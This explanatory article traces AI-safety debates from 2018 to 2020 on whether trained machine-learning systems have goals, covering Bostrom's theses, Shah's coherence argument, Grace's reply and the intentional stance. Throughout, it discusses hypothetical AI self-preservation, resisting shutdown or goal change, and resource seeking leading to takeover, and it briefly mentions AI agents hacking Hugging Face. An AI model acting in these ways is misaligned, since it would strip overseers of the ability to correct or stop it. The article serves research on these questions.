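# Rethinking goal-directedness for machine-learning systems, 2018 to 2020

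## The fixed final goal and why it fitted trained systems badly

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, goal-directedness is the degree to which a system pursues outcomes in a way that adapts to new circumstances. A dog that finds another way round a closed gate is more goal-directed than a clockwork toy that keeps walking into a wall. The concept matters because the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous are about goals. In the versions that philosophers and researchers developed in the 2000s and early 2010s, an advanced AI has one fixed goal and does whatever best serves it. From late 2018, several safety researchers, chiefly Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, asked what having a goal could mean for a system produced by machine learning, in which engineers train a program on data instead of writing its behaviour by hand.

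### The older argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University, set out much of the older argument in two papers. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that its designers would specify its original motivations, which need not resemble human ones. His example was a machine whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team could build it by mistake, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would also resist any attempt to change its goal. It would destroy people and their cities without malice, because they are made of material it could use.

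Paperclips are this machine's final goal, meaning it pursues them for their own sake. Steel, electricity and its own continued operation are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they lead to more paperclips.

Nine years later, Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated two theses on which most of the argument depends. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to see that paperclips are not worth the trouble. Bostrom's reply drew partly on David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but it does not depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a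 machine could be superb at choosing means and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently desires to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not stay intelligent for long.

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns means. Some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed five:

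- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal;
- keeping its final goals unchanged, because a future self with different goals would work for something else;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning gives better decisions;
- better technology, because it yields more of what the agent values from the same inputs;
- resources, because nearly every project uses matter and energy.

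He credited the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who in 2008 had described such tendencies as "basic drives" of advanced AI systems.

A modest goal does not obviously help. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and maximises the probability of having them. After making them, it can recount them, then build better instruments and count again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has a reason to keep checking, and to gather resources to do so, as long as checking sacrifices nothing it cares about and no other action would serve its goal better. Bostrom did qualify the thesis: expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources or that faces rivals of similar power.

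In the older picture, an advanced AI has a final goal, which can be almost anything however intelligent the AI is, and power and survival are useful means to most such goals. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, called the practical consequence the "Misspecified Goal argument". According to this argument, a very intelligent system will make long-term plans for its goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, it will end up working against its designers.

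Bostrom's two theses support every step in this chain except the first. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and convergence concerns what an agent has reason to do once it has a final goal. Neither gives any reason to think that a particular machine, built in a particular way, will have a final goal. Bostrom knew that his reasoning depended on having such a goal. In the 2003 paper he argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would stay friendly, since changing the goal would make its achievement less likely. He then pointed out that this need not hold for human beings, whose evolved drives compete and who may have no top goal. It holds for a machine with "a definite, declarative goal-structure", and he took that as a good reason to build machines with one. This was a sensible enough recommendation to engineers, but machine learning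 produced systems without such a structure.

### What training puts into a network

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a picture as a list of pixel values, combines them with the weights by multiplying and adding, and outputs a list of scores for labels such as "cat" and "dog". The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first.

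In supervised learning, engineers supply examples together with the right answers. A loss function L gives one number for how far the network's outputs lie from those answers. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, then changes every weight a little in whatever direction lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. After many such steps, the network labels the examples well. Language models get most of their training in much the same way, with the next word of a text as the right answer.

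Reinforcement learning suits tasks for which nobody can list right answers in advance, such as a long video game. The system observes its situation and acts, and the training program returns a number, the reward, which might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The rule that fixes what the system does in each situation is its policy, and in modern systems the policy is itself a neural network. Training shifts the weights so that actions which tended to precede high reward become more likely. In the textbook formulation, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

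r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With either method, engineers hope for generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs that never occurred in training.

Engineers write a loss or reward function for the training program, but they do not directly write a goal into the trained system. The function scores the system's behaviour, and the scores determine how the weights change. The network need not contain a copy of the function, and after training the policy can run without any reward. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Ngo described the process in similar terms. He said that engineers give a system a feedback signal and adjust the whole system in response, so gradient descent shapes all the parts to work together.

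A policy that earned the highest possible reward in every possible situation would act exactly as if reward were its goal. But actual training covers only a tiny share of possible situations, and many different settings of the weights do equally well on that share. Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot with a reward for each parcel that lands in the red bin, and the red bin always stands beside the door. The resulting policy might steer towards red objects, steer towards the door, or replay a memorised sequence of motor commands. All of these earn the same reward in training, so the reward function does not determine which one the robot learns. If someone then moves the bin, the robot's behaviour will depend on which policy it learned.

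For this reason, Ngo (2020) argued in *AGI safety from first principles* that when engineers train systems to do well on many novel tasks, they should treat an objective function as a tool for shaping a system's motivations and thinking, not as a specification of the goal they want it to have. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks.)

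### Design objectives and a system's own goals

Ngo's report distinguishes a system's design objective, which is what designers or a selection process have picked it to do well at, from the system's own goal, which is what it is itself trying to achieve. The older argument rests on an unstated assumption that the two match. This assumption is harmless if designers write the goal directly into the machine, but it is a substantial further claim if they train the machine.

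Ngo illustrated the gap with insects. Ants and bees contribute to complex hierarchical societies because evolution gave them the instincts to do so. No single ant needs any notion of the colony's success, or of how carrying a particular leaf will promote it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". Ngo applied the phrase to image classifiers, which can label photographs accurately without representing labelling as their job. He thought it probably also applied to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which DeepMind and OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. His caution about these two systems seems right. Unlike a classifier, which produces one answer and stops, they take thousands of actions to win a game, and their wins don't show whether anything inside them represents winning.

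A system can have goals even if nobody wrote one in. Many people are goal-directed, as Shah observed, although there is "no goal baked into the brain" that they consult when they choose what to do. Training might likewise produce a system with goals of its own. Whether it does, and which goals result, depends on the particular system and its training, and cannot be determined from the design objective alone.

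A system without a goal can still be harmful. Ngo distinguished three ways in which AI systems might end up with too much power over people. They might pursue power as a means to something else, pursue it for its own sake, or acquire it without aiming at it, for instance because people hand it to them. A program that trades stocks very well, with no understanding of how its trades affect society, could gain a great deal of influence in the third way. The older argument from instrumental convergence concerns only the first way, so even if it is sound, it covers only part of the danger.

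The distinction also weakens one reason for optimism. On the older picture, a machine would pursue whatever goal its designer specified, so a designer who specified the right goal could expect the machine to pursue it and guard it against change. Bostrom's advice to make friendliness the top goal relies on this expectation. With a trained system, even a flawless reward function does not guarantee that the system's own goal, if it has one, matches what the designers intended.

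### The writings, December 2018 to January 2021

When Filan (2020) interviewed him on another subject, Shah was a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and about to join DeepMind as a research scientist. He opened the discussion with four short essays in a series on value learning, the problem of getting an AI to infer what people want. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* came out in December 2018, followed by an essay on coherence arguments on 3 December. In that essay, he argued that one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes). He then asked whether people would build goal-directed systems anyway.

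In the last of the four, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, published on 7 January 2019, Shah (2019) recalled entering the field thinking that the task was to give an AI the "right" utility function. In what he read, he found a "pervasive assumption" that any superintelligent agent must be maximising some such function over the long term. Authors seldom stated this assumption but drew inferences that depended on it, which made it hard to notice and question. Shah suggested that researchers also consider other designs, such as a system that follows instructions in ordinary language and has enough common sense not to stop its user from changing them. He did not claim to know how to build such a system, but argued that nobody yet knew enough to rule it out.

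Eric Drexler reached a related view from a different starting point. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published his long technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, in January 2019. Drexler (2019) wrote that earlier studies had typically imagined AI as a mind in a "rational utility-directed agent", an abstraction that theorists first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed studying instead how research and development produces AI systems and what tasks they perform. He called the resulting model Comprehensive AI Services. In it, agents are one class of product among many, and progress in AI does not depend on them.

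Ngo, who has worked as a research engineer at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, had been discussing these ideas with Drexler for several months. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, published on 12 January, Ngo (2019) called them important and well worth engaging with, but remained sceptical of many of the conclusions. He published two more essays that winter. On 21 January he distinguished between arguments for working on AI safety that people tended to treat as one, and on 11 February he questioned whether the mathematical notion of coherent preferences applies usefully to real-world behaviour.

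His fullest statement is *AGI safety from first principles*, a report of about 15,000 words. In the part on goals and agency, dated 29 September 2020, he distinguishes design objectives from goals and proposes analysing agency as six abilities that come in degrees. He wrote the report because he was dissatisfied with the existing arguments. The early ones had become less relevant to modern machine learning, and the recent ones were scattered and brief. On 18 January 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman closed the period with a literature review on goal-directedness, which collected researchers' intuitions about the concept and turned them into tests for any future definition.

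Shah and Ngo both still saw a risk from AI. In the comments under his first essay, Shah wrote that he agreed with the Misspecified Goal argument, provided that the AI has goals, and he thought it quite likely that superintelligent systems would by default be goal-directed, for economic reasons. In an August 2019 interview, recorded in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave an "extremely rough" estimate of about a 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by optimising against people, even without extra effort from those already worried about it. That estimate is optimistic by the standards of the field, but it leaves roughly a 10 per cent chance of such an extinction. Ngo's report defends the case for concern. Its central argument is that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo held that, without a concerted effort at prevention,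 there is a significant chance that people will build superintelligent agents with large-scale goals that conflict with human goals, and lose control of the future to them.

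## Why a utility function can describe any behaviour

Bostrom's theses leave open whether a capable machine will have a final goal. Some people in AI safety thought a mathematical argument showed that it would. They reasoned that an agent with inconsistent preferences loses by its own standards, and that a very capable agent will avoid such losses and so act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Such an agent sounds a lot like the paperclip machine. In December 2018 Shah replied, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, that the conclusion is nearly empty, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. The essay's title now has "entail" in place of "imply".

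### Money pumps and the theorem

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and a penny, and it accepts. The trader then offers a banana for the cherry and a penny, and finally an apple for the banana and a penny, and the agent accepts both offers. It now has an apple again, but three cents less. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money, which is why such a scheme is called a money pump.

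Coherence arguments generalise this example. They hold that if an agent's preferences break certain rules, it will follow a strategy that some other strategy beats for certain in at least one situation and never does worse than. The best-known set of rules comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to a set of possible outcomes, and it has four axioms:

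- completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N;
- continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M;
- independence: mixing L and M with the same chance of a third lottery does not change which of them it prefers.

The fruit trader's victim breaks the second axiom. The theorem says that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when

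Σ p_L(o) u(o) > Σ p_M(o) u(o)

where p_L(o) is the probability of outcome o under lottery L, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If u is 10 for an apple, 4 for a banana and 0 for a cherry, the agent prefers an even chance of an apple or a cherry, worth 5, to a banana for certain, worth 4. The theorem itself does not mention traders or losses. Money pumps are reasons to accept the axioms, and the theorem starts from there.

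In a later comment on his essay, Shah suggested reading the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With N outcomes, a full record of an agent's choices has to state which member it takes from each of N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten outcomes. If the choices are transitive, one ranking of the ten outcomes contains the same information. Even ten outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries, so nobody could write down a choice for every pair of lotteries, but if the axioms hold, ten numbers are enough to work out all the choices. The axioms don't restrict which outcomes get higher numbers, so an agent can prefer cherries to apples, or a world in which a robot has just twitched to a world full of paperclips.

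### From consistent choices to a dangerous machine

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, describes the prediction that people drew from this mathematics: we should expect artificial general intelligence to behave as if it were maximising expected utility. He traces the argument to Omohundro and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Shah often heard a longer version, which he later set out in four steps:

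1. People will build superintelligent agents.
2. Such an agent will follow the principles of rationality, and so will satisfy the axioms.
3. One can therefore model it as maximising expected utility.
4. It will therefore pursue the convergent instrumental goals, such as resources and survival, and kill everyone.

One argument for the second step is that people would be unlikely to spot an inconsistency in an agent much more intelligent than they are. If they could spot it, the agent could too, and would either correct it or decide it wasn't worth correcting.

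Shah's quickest way to cast doubt on the conclusion was to consider a world without chance, where the AI can predict exactly what will follow from each action. If the argument works at all, it should still work there. But such a world has no uncertain lotteries to choose between, so the axioms require little more than transitivity: if a machine prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. It would be very surprising if human extinction followed from that requirement.

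### The construction and the twitching robot

Shah's main argument is a recipe for a utility function. Take any policy at all. Let h be a history, meaning everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions, and let a be an action it could take next. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the most any agent can get. So the policy maximises U, whatever the policy is.

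Consider a robot that only twitches. At each of three steps it could either twitch or drop a coin into a jar, and it always twitches. Along the path it actually takes, the recipe gives these values:

| Step | History so far | U for twitching | U for dropping a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing yet | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | twitch | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | twitch, twitch | 1 | 0 |

The robot's total is 3. The other seven possible sequences of three actions all contain at least one coin, so none of them totals more than 2. For example, twitch, coin, twitch scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. By this measure the robot is a perfect maximiser of expected utility, and no trader can exploit it.

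The recipe needs a small repair when an agent's actions can affect how long it keeps acting. Suppose the robot wears out after three twitches, but could spend its first step on maintenance and then twitch ten times. Maintenance followed by ten twitches scores 10, while twitching immediately scores only 3, so the robot's behaviour no longer maximises U. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed this out in a comment on Shah's essay, and proposed giving a score of 0 to every step after the first departure from the policy. Shah agreed, and said he had been assuming that the process never ends.

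Several readers objected that a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would be dangerous, since it might gather spare parts and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Shah accepted this, but the robot in his example doesn't want to twitch. It could be just a random number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks down on Tuesday, the recipe yields a utility function that gives the top score to breaking down on Tuesday. An observer writes this function afterwards to describe what the robot did, and the robot never consults it.

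Shah gave two more examples: an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent with a randomly generated response to each history. All three examples maximise expected utility, though none is goal-directed in any ordinary sense. The argument's fourth step therefore does not follow from its third. A superintelligent system may well count as an expected utility maximiser, but so does everything else, so this is no reason to expect it to seek resources or resist being switched off.

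The fact that a utility function can describe any behaviour also weakens the warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. For example, a function might score some histories 1 and the rest 0, but mistakenly give a 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. That function is slightly wrong, and the worst result of the mistake is a sore toe. The warning has force when the mistake concerns something broad that the system is steering towards, which already assumes that the system has a goal.

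One objection is that a twitching robot is not intelligent. Shah replied that a machine could be intelligent without its intelligence affecting its actions. It might contain a superb model of how the world will develop and how to change it, but the model would have no effect on what the machine does. He agreed "wholeheartedly" that nobody would build such a thing. The case for expecting goals then depends on facts about builders, including their economic reasons for wanting agents, and not on the theorem alone. He also granted that a system with an explicitly written utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple for somebody to write it down.

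### States of the world or whole histories

The recipe works because U may depend on the whole history. If it may depend only on the state of the world, meaning a snapshot of how things are at one moment, the fruit trader's victim can no longer be excused. Write u(apple, 10) for the value of holding an apple and ten cents. If the agent accepts each trade because it prefers the resulting state, then

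u(apple, 10) < u(cherry, 9) < u(banana, 8) < u(apple, 7)

and it prefers an apple and seven cents to an apple and ten. No agent that likes money has a utility function of that kind. A function over histories has no such difficulty, because it can give its highest value to having gone round the circle.

The restriction has less effect on the twitching robot. If twitching leaves the world unchanged, the robot finishes with an empty jar, and a state-based function fits this behaviour only if it assigns an empty jar at least as much utility as a jar with coins in it. That is already a claim about the robot's preferences, and it rules out any function on which coins are valuable. But a function that assigns every state the same utility still fits this behaviour, and every other behaviour too.

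It is also hard to keep histories out of states. If the robot writes each action in a logbook, the final state contains the whole history and Shah's recipe works again. One participant in a later discussion noted that even a preference never to use one's little finger can be rewritten as an absurdly complicated preference about the exact state of the world on 1 January 2050, since the physical laws preserve all the details. A useful restriction therefore also has to ignore most of those details. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves that coherence does exclude some behaviour under a strong restriction, where only the final state has value and no earlier step gives a reward. The proof depends on that restriction, and it fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in.

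The researcher Alex Turner asked what most reward functions favour, rather than whether some function can describe a harmless machine's behaviour. He proved that if the reward for each state is drawn independently at random, and the agent cares enough about the distant future, the best policies tend to steer towards positions that keep more final states within reach. The twitching robot is still possible, but untypical. Turner acknowledged that engineers do not draw reward functions at random, though he thought this mattered little. His theorem also concerns policies that are optimal for a reward, so it cannot show that a trained network will try to maximise one.

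Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) is the most careful examination of the choice between states and histories in this period. Ngo was responding to Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent, meaning that their preferences are consistent. (In his report of the following year, Ngo used "coherence" for how far a system is unified behind one plan.) He pointed out that the theorem concerns an agent's preferences at one moment, between hypothetical lotteries with known probabilities. Yudkowsky's claim is about what observers see an agent with imperfect information do over time. Applying the theorem to that claim requires a definition of coherent behaviour over time.

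Ngo tried two definitions, both based on a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent in some state chooses an action and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. In the first, the agent has preferences between states. In the second, it has preferences between trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. His test case was a traveller who goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each leg. This is incoherent if the traveller values money and has preferences between states, but a traveller with preferences between trajectories may simply like round trips.

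Yudkowsky used cases like this as examples of incoherence, so he seems to have had states in mind. But the state definition excludes some reasonable wishes. Suppose a writer wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. A snapshot of the world would not be enough to tell whether she had succeeded, since records can disappear or be false. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and would not be content to play only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Many moral views also concern how one acts along the way, as does the time limit on a task in Drexler's services model.

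The trajectory definition allows all of these wishes, but it doesn't rule out any behaviour. For any finite stretch of behaviour, the trajectory that occurred was the best possible one according to some preference, so no observation could count as incoherent. Ngo therefore rejected using the definition to predict what advanced AI will look like. The state definition would at least yield some predictions, but only if it also excluded agents that are indifferent to too much, and he knew of no convincing argument that advanced AI will have preferences of that kind.

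A commenter replied that distant goals make the state definition more realistic. An agent with a distant goal values most of its actions only as a means, so it has little reason to care which route it takes. That seems right, and it helps to explain why the argument is persuasive when one is thinking of a paperclip maximiser. It does not apply to systems with near-term goals or no goals. Ngo later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the post's general argument.

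### Was the argument ever about goalless systems?

One reviewer of Shah's essay accepted the mathematics but thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky's claim. The reviewer took Yudkowsky to mean that if an agent is goal-directed, it must maximise expected utility, and so expected utility is the right tool for studying it. The older literature gives this reading some support. Near the start of his 2008 paper on basic drives, Omohundro defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish. Yudkowsky had also allowed for exceptions. He put the probability at 75 per cent that any agent powerful enough to threaten human existence would have gone through strong, general optimisation, which suggests that he did not regard this as a theorem.

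Shah replied that he had missed that point deliberately. He wanted to correct an impression that audiences got from talks and essays on coherence, whether or not the speakers and writers intended it. The reviewer's reading may well be the better account of what Yudkowsky meant, but it doesn't undermine Shah's conclusion, because an argument about how goal-directed agents should reason cannot also establish that an AI will be goal-directed.

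*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, from December 2019, likewise calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the theorem and goal-directedness. Shah thought the proposed connection relied on an idea of goal-directedness he had already considered and rejected. Others have tried to separate real goals from trivial ones by how briefly the utility function can be described, a test that requires more than the theorem.

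### Consistency as a pressure

Katja Grace (2021) gave a more far-reaching reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argued that Shah had shown only that coherence rules out no behaviour with certainty, while prediction depends on whether it makes some behaviours more likely than others. She also objected that he had looked only at behaviour, whereas coherence concerns how behaviour fits with the preferences and beliefs that produce it. An observer can always invent preferences that make an agent's behaviour coherent, but the agent's actual preferences may still conflict, and then something in or around it has a reason to change them.

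Grace's clearest example is a shopping assistant. It agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for a membership whose extra classes it cannot attend. An observer could say that it likes this exact sequence of deals. But if it internally has separate preferences for gym access, better access and saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money it values and has a reason to stop. Grace compared this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

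Grace named three ways this pressure could work: an agent may reform itself, its makers or the process that selects it may reform it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. She expected reform to make an agent less conflicted but otherwise leave it much as it was. An agent that is sometimes willing to trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. Since it no longer works against itself, it will more effectively pursue what it already wanted, which makes it more goal-directed.

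She made only modest claims about the strength of this force. People are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and a creature without anything like preferences may not be subject to the force at all. One commenter added that an agent could protect itself from a particular money pump with a simple fix and leave its other preferences inconsistent.

The exchange beneath Grace's essay narrowed the disagreement considerably. Shah said that her argument works if one assumes at the start that a system cares about fairly simple things, but that this already assumes goal-directedness. It was unclear to him that systems such as old-fashioned expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, or GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything. Grace proposed distinguishing systems that weakly have goals, with some drive towards something at least some of the time,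 from those that strongly have goals and pursue them consistently and effectively. Coherence pressure could move a system from weak goals to strong ones. Shah agreed that this argument made sense, though he didn't know how strong the effect was. He still thought the step from being intelligent to weakly having goals was poorly supported.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary Grace wrote afterwards, states that coherence fits any behaviour and does not logically require goal-directedness. Shah told her it looked good to him. Some of the earlier disagreement had been about the word "imply". Rob Bensinger, another commenter, observed that in ordinary speech it often means "make likely", while Shah meant strict logical consequence. Bensinger suggested "entail" for the title of Shah's essay, which now uses it.

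Ngo was less satisfied with Grace's appeal to preferences inside the agent. Grace described these preferences as whatever tends to produce certain outcomes across many circumstances, which again defines them by behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a computer game, where a character dies on reaching zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are obviously related to health, but nobody knows how many a real person has. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a consistent system of health points would be very useful to a doctor deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would be a poor guide for anyone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and metabolism. Utilities may likewise be useful for comparing options but reveal little about how a trained network will work inside, and the case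 for AI risk needs at least some knowledge of those inner workings.

### Training as the missing premise

In 2026 the dispute resumed in the comments on Shah's essay. A commenter who had written on coherence before argued that Shah's objection did not address how the argument works in practice. According to the commenter, almost any reinforcement learning that scores later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles, and evolution does the same to animals. A utility function could in theory favour a particular circular history, but training would "crush out" such a preference. The commenter cited the hack of the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents, and thought that systems full of arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

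Another participant replied that this argument has two parts: first, that outcomes matter to the agent, for some reason still to be supplied, and second, that a highly competent agent to whom outcomes matter will pursue power and survival. Shah claimed only that the second part needs the first. Training that grades outcomes is a good candidate for the missing reason, especially now that developers rely on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. But this is a fact about how people train AI, so anyone who offers it as the reason concedes that the mathematics was not enough.

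A third commenter objected that "coherence arguments" had always been a broad family that included arguments about training. The reply reserved the name for a result about agents that steer effectively towards outcomes, as distinct from a prediction about what developers will do. It also described a case where the result fails, in which a class of teenagers plays a pretend stock market only to make the share prices show numbers they find funny. They would leave easy profits untaken. The objector answered that these players would soon run out of money and leave trading to players with coherent strategies. That is plausible because a market removes those who lose, but it assumes that at least a few players are trying to make money.

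The argument from training is much better than the argument from the theorem alone, because training could change a system. Which behaviours it can remove depends on what the grader measures. If a warehouse robot twitches before each delivery and loses reward for the delay, training will tend to eliminate the twitch. But if the grader counts only delivered parcels and the robot has time to spare, the twitch doesn't reduce its reward and may stay.

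## Recognising a goal from behaviour in new situations

Since any behaviour fits some utility function, a useful notion of a goal has to exclude some behaviour. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compared two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, a standard procedure for two-player games. It works through every possible continuation to the end of the game, assumes that each side always makes its best move, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other program looks up each position in a table and plays the move listed there. The table needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, because each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross. If the table lists the minimax player's moves, the two programs will play every game identically.

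Suppose the rule is reversed, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses, and a player has two squares of the top row with the third free. The table still lists the third square, so the table player completes the row and loses. The minimax player takes the rules as an input, so it recalculates and plays elsewhere if it can. Intuitively, the minimax player was trying to win all along and the table player was not, although their earlier games did not show this difference.

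Shah derived a test from this. A system is goal-directed if one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve a particular goal. The test suits the argument about AI risk, which depends on predictions about new circumstances. For example, some people expect an AI to resist being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. They are predicting what it will do in a situation it may never have met in training.

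Shah acknowledged that the test does not specify which goals count. The goal "do whatever the table lists" predicts the table player perfectly under any rules. He wanted to count human well-being as a goal and exclude "follow this particular policy" and "pick actions that start with the letter A", but he did not know how to define the distinction in theory. One commenter proposed that the measure of a good action must not depend on how the program represents its actions. That would exclude the letter "A" goal, since renaming the actions would change the choice, but not the table goal. Readers also asked about a system that does whatever some person would approve of. Shah had at first called such systems "not goal-directed". He later said he would no longer do so, though he still saw an important difference between pursuing one's own goals and pursuing someone else's.

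Failure at a new task is poor evidence that a system has no goal, because the system may be skilfully pursuing the wrong one. A minimax program with the old winning rule written into its code would go on making rows of three after the rule was reversed, and would lose exactly as the table player does. A board that cannot arise in normal play would separate the two, because the table has no entry for it. Similarly, if the warehouse robot has learned to steer towards the door, it will miss the red bin once the bin has moved, and so will a robot that replays memorised motor commands. If the usual path is blocked, only the first robot will find another way to the door.

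### Goals and ignorance

Shah warned that, even under his own test, people who say a system has a goal may only be showing that they don't understand how it works. People once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods. They attributed the complexity of living things to a designer until the theory of natural selection allowed more detailed predictions, for instance about how fast species change. The same can happen with AI. Someone who knows only that OpenAI Five wins at Dota 2 will predict that it will do whatever wins. But someone who also knows that it learned by playing against itself can guess that it has never faced certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly.

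If the Misspecified Goal argument relied on this habit, it would run as follows: nobody knows what a superintelligent machine would do, so we model it as pursuing a goal, so it will gather power and resources. Shah did not think anyone would endorse the argument in that form, but he suspected it had some influence. A prediction drawn from ignorance should become less confident in extreme situations, but this one becomes more confident.

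Saying that a system pursues a goal can mean either that the speaker has no better model of the system or that predictions based on the goal are accurate and precise. Only the second meaning gives much reason to worry about power-seeking, and it requires a record of successful predictions in varied situations.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The idea that goals are useful for prediction goes back to Dennett, who distinguished several stances towards a system. In the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and the arrangement of its parts. In the design stance, we assume that each part works as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing its wiring. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and predict that it will act to satisfy its desires, given its beliefs.

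In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discussed three of Dennett's examples: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its parabolic path to be explained. A thermostat can be described about equally simply by its mechanism ("if it is too cold, start heating") or by a goal ("keep the room near the chosen temperature"). For the computer, they chose the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would mostly be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

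The stance offers an answer to the problem of the twitching robot. One can describe the robot as maximising a utility function, but that description doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour. The test is whether a description in terms of goals does better than the alternatives. Xu and Rivera (2024) summarise this view in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. On their summary, there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only facts about how well it can be modelled as one.

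Ngo objected that the intentional stance works only if observers already know roughly which goals a system is likely to have. A mouse that turns left towards some cheese may want the cheese, or warmth, or to get away from a noise on its right. Observers infer that it wants the cheese because they know what mice eat, but they have no comparable knowledge about an unfamiliar AI.

One reply is that goals are compressible, meaning that they have short descriptions, and few short descriptions exist. Fewer than 2²¹ descriptions, about two million, have 20 binary digits or fewer. A system that makes 100 choices between two options can behave in 2¹⁰⁰ different ways, a number with 31 digits. If one of the short goals predicts all 100 choices, coincidence is a very unlikely explanation. This is a good reply, but it still requires some prior knowledge. "Get the cheese" is short only in a language that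 has a word for cheese, so choosing the language already makes some goals more likely than others.

### The shortest description

In a December 2019 comment, Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's mathematics but thought it was missing a connection to description length. He proposed that a system seems goal-directed to an observer if the observer can best predict it by modelling it as maximising expected utility. He also proposed that a system is goal-directed, more or less independently of the observer, if the shortest computer program that predicts its behaviour models it in the same way.

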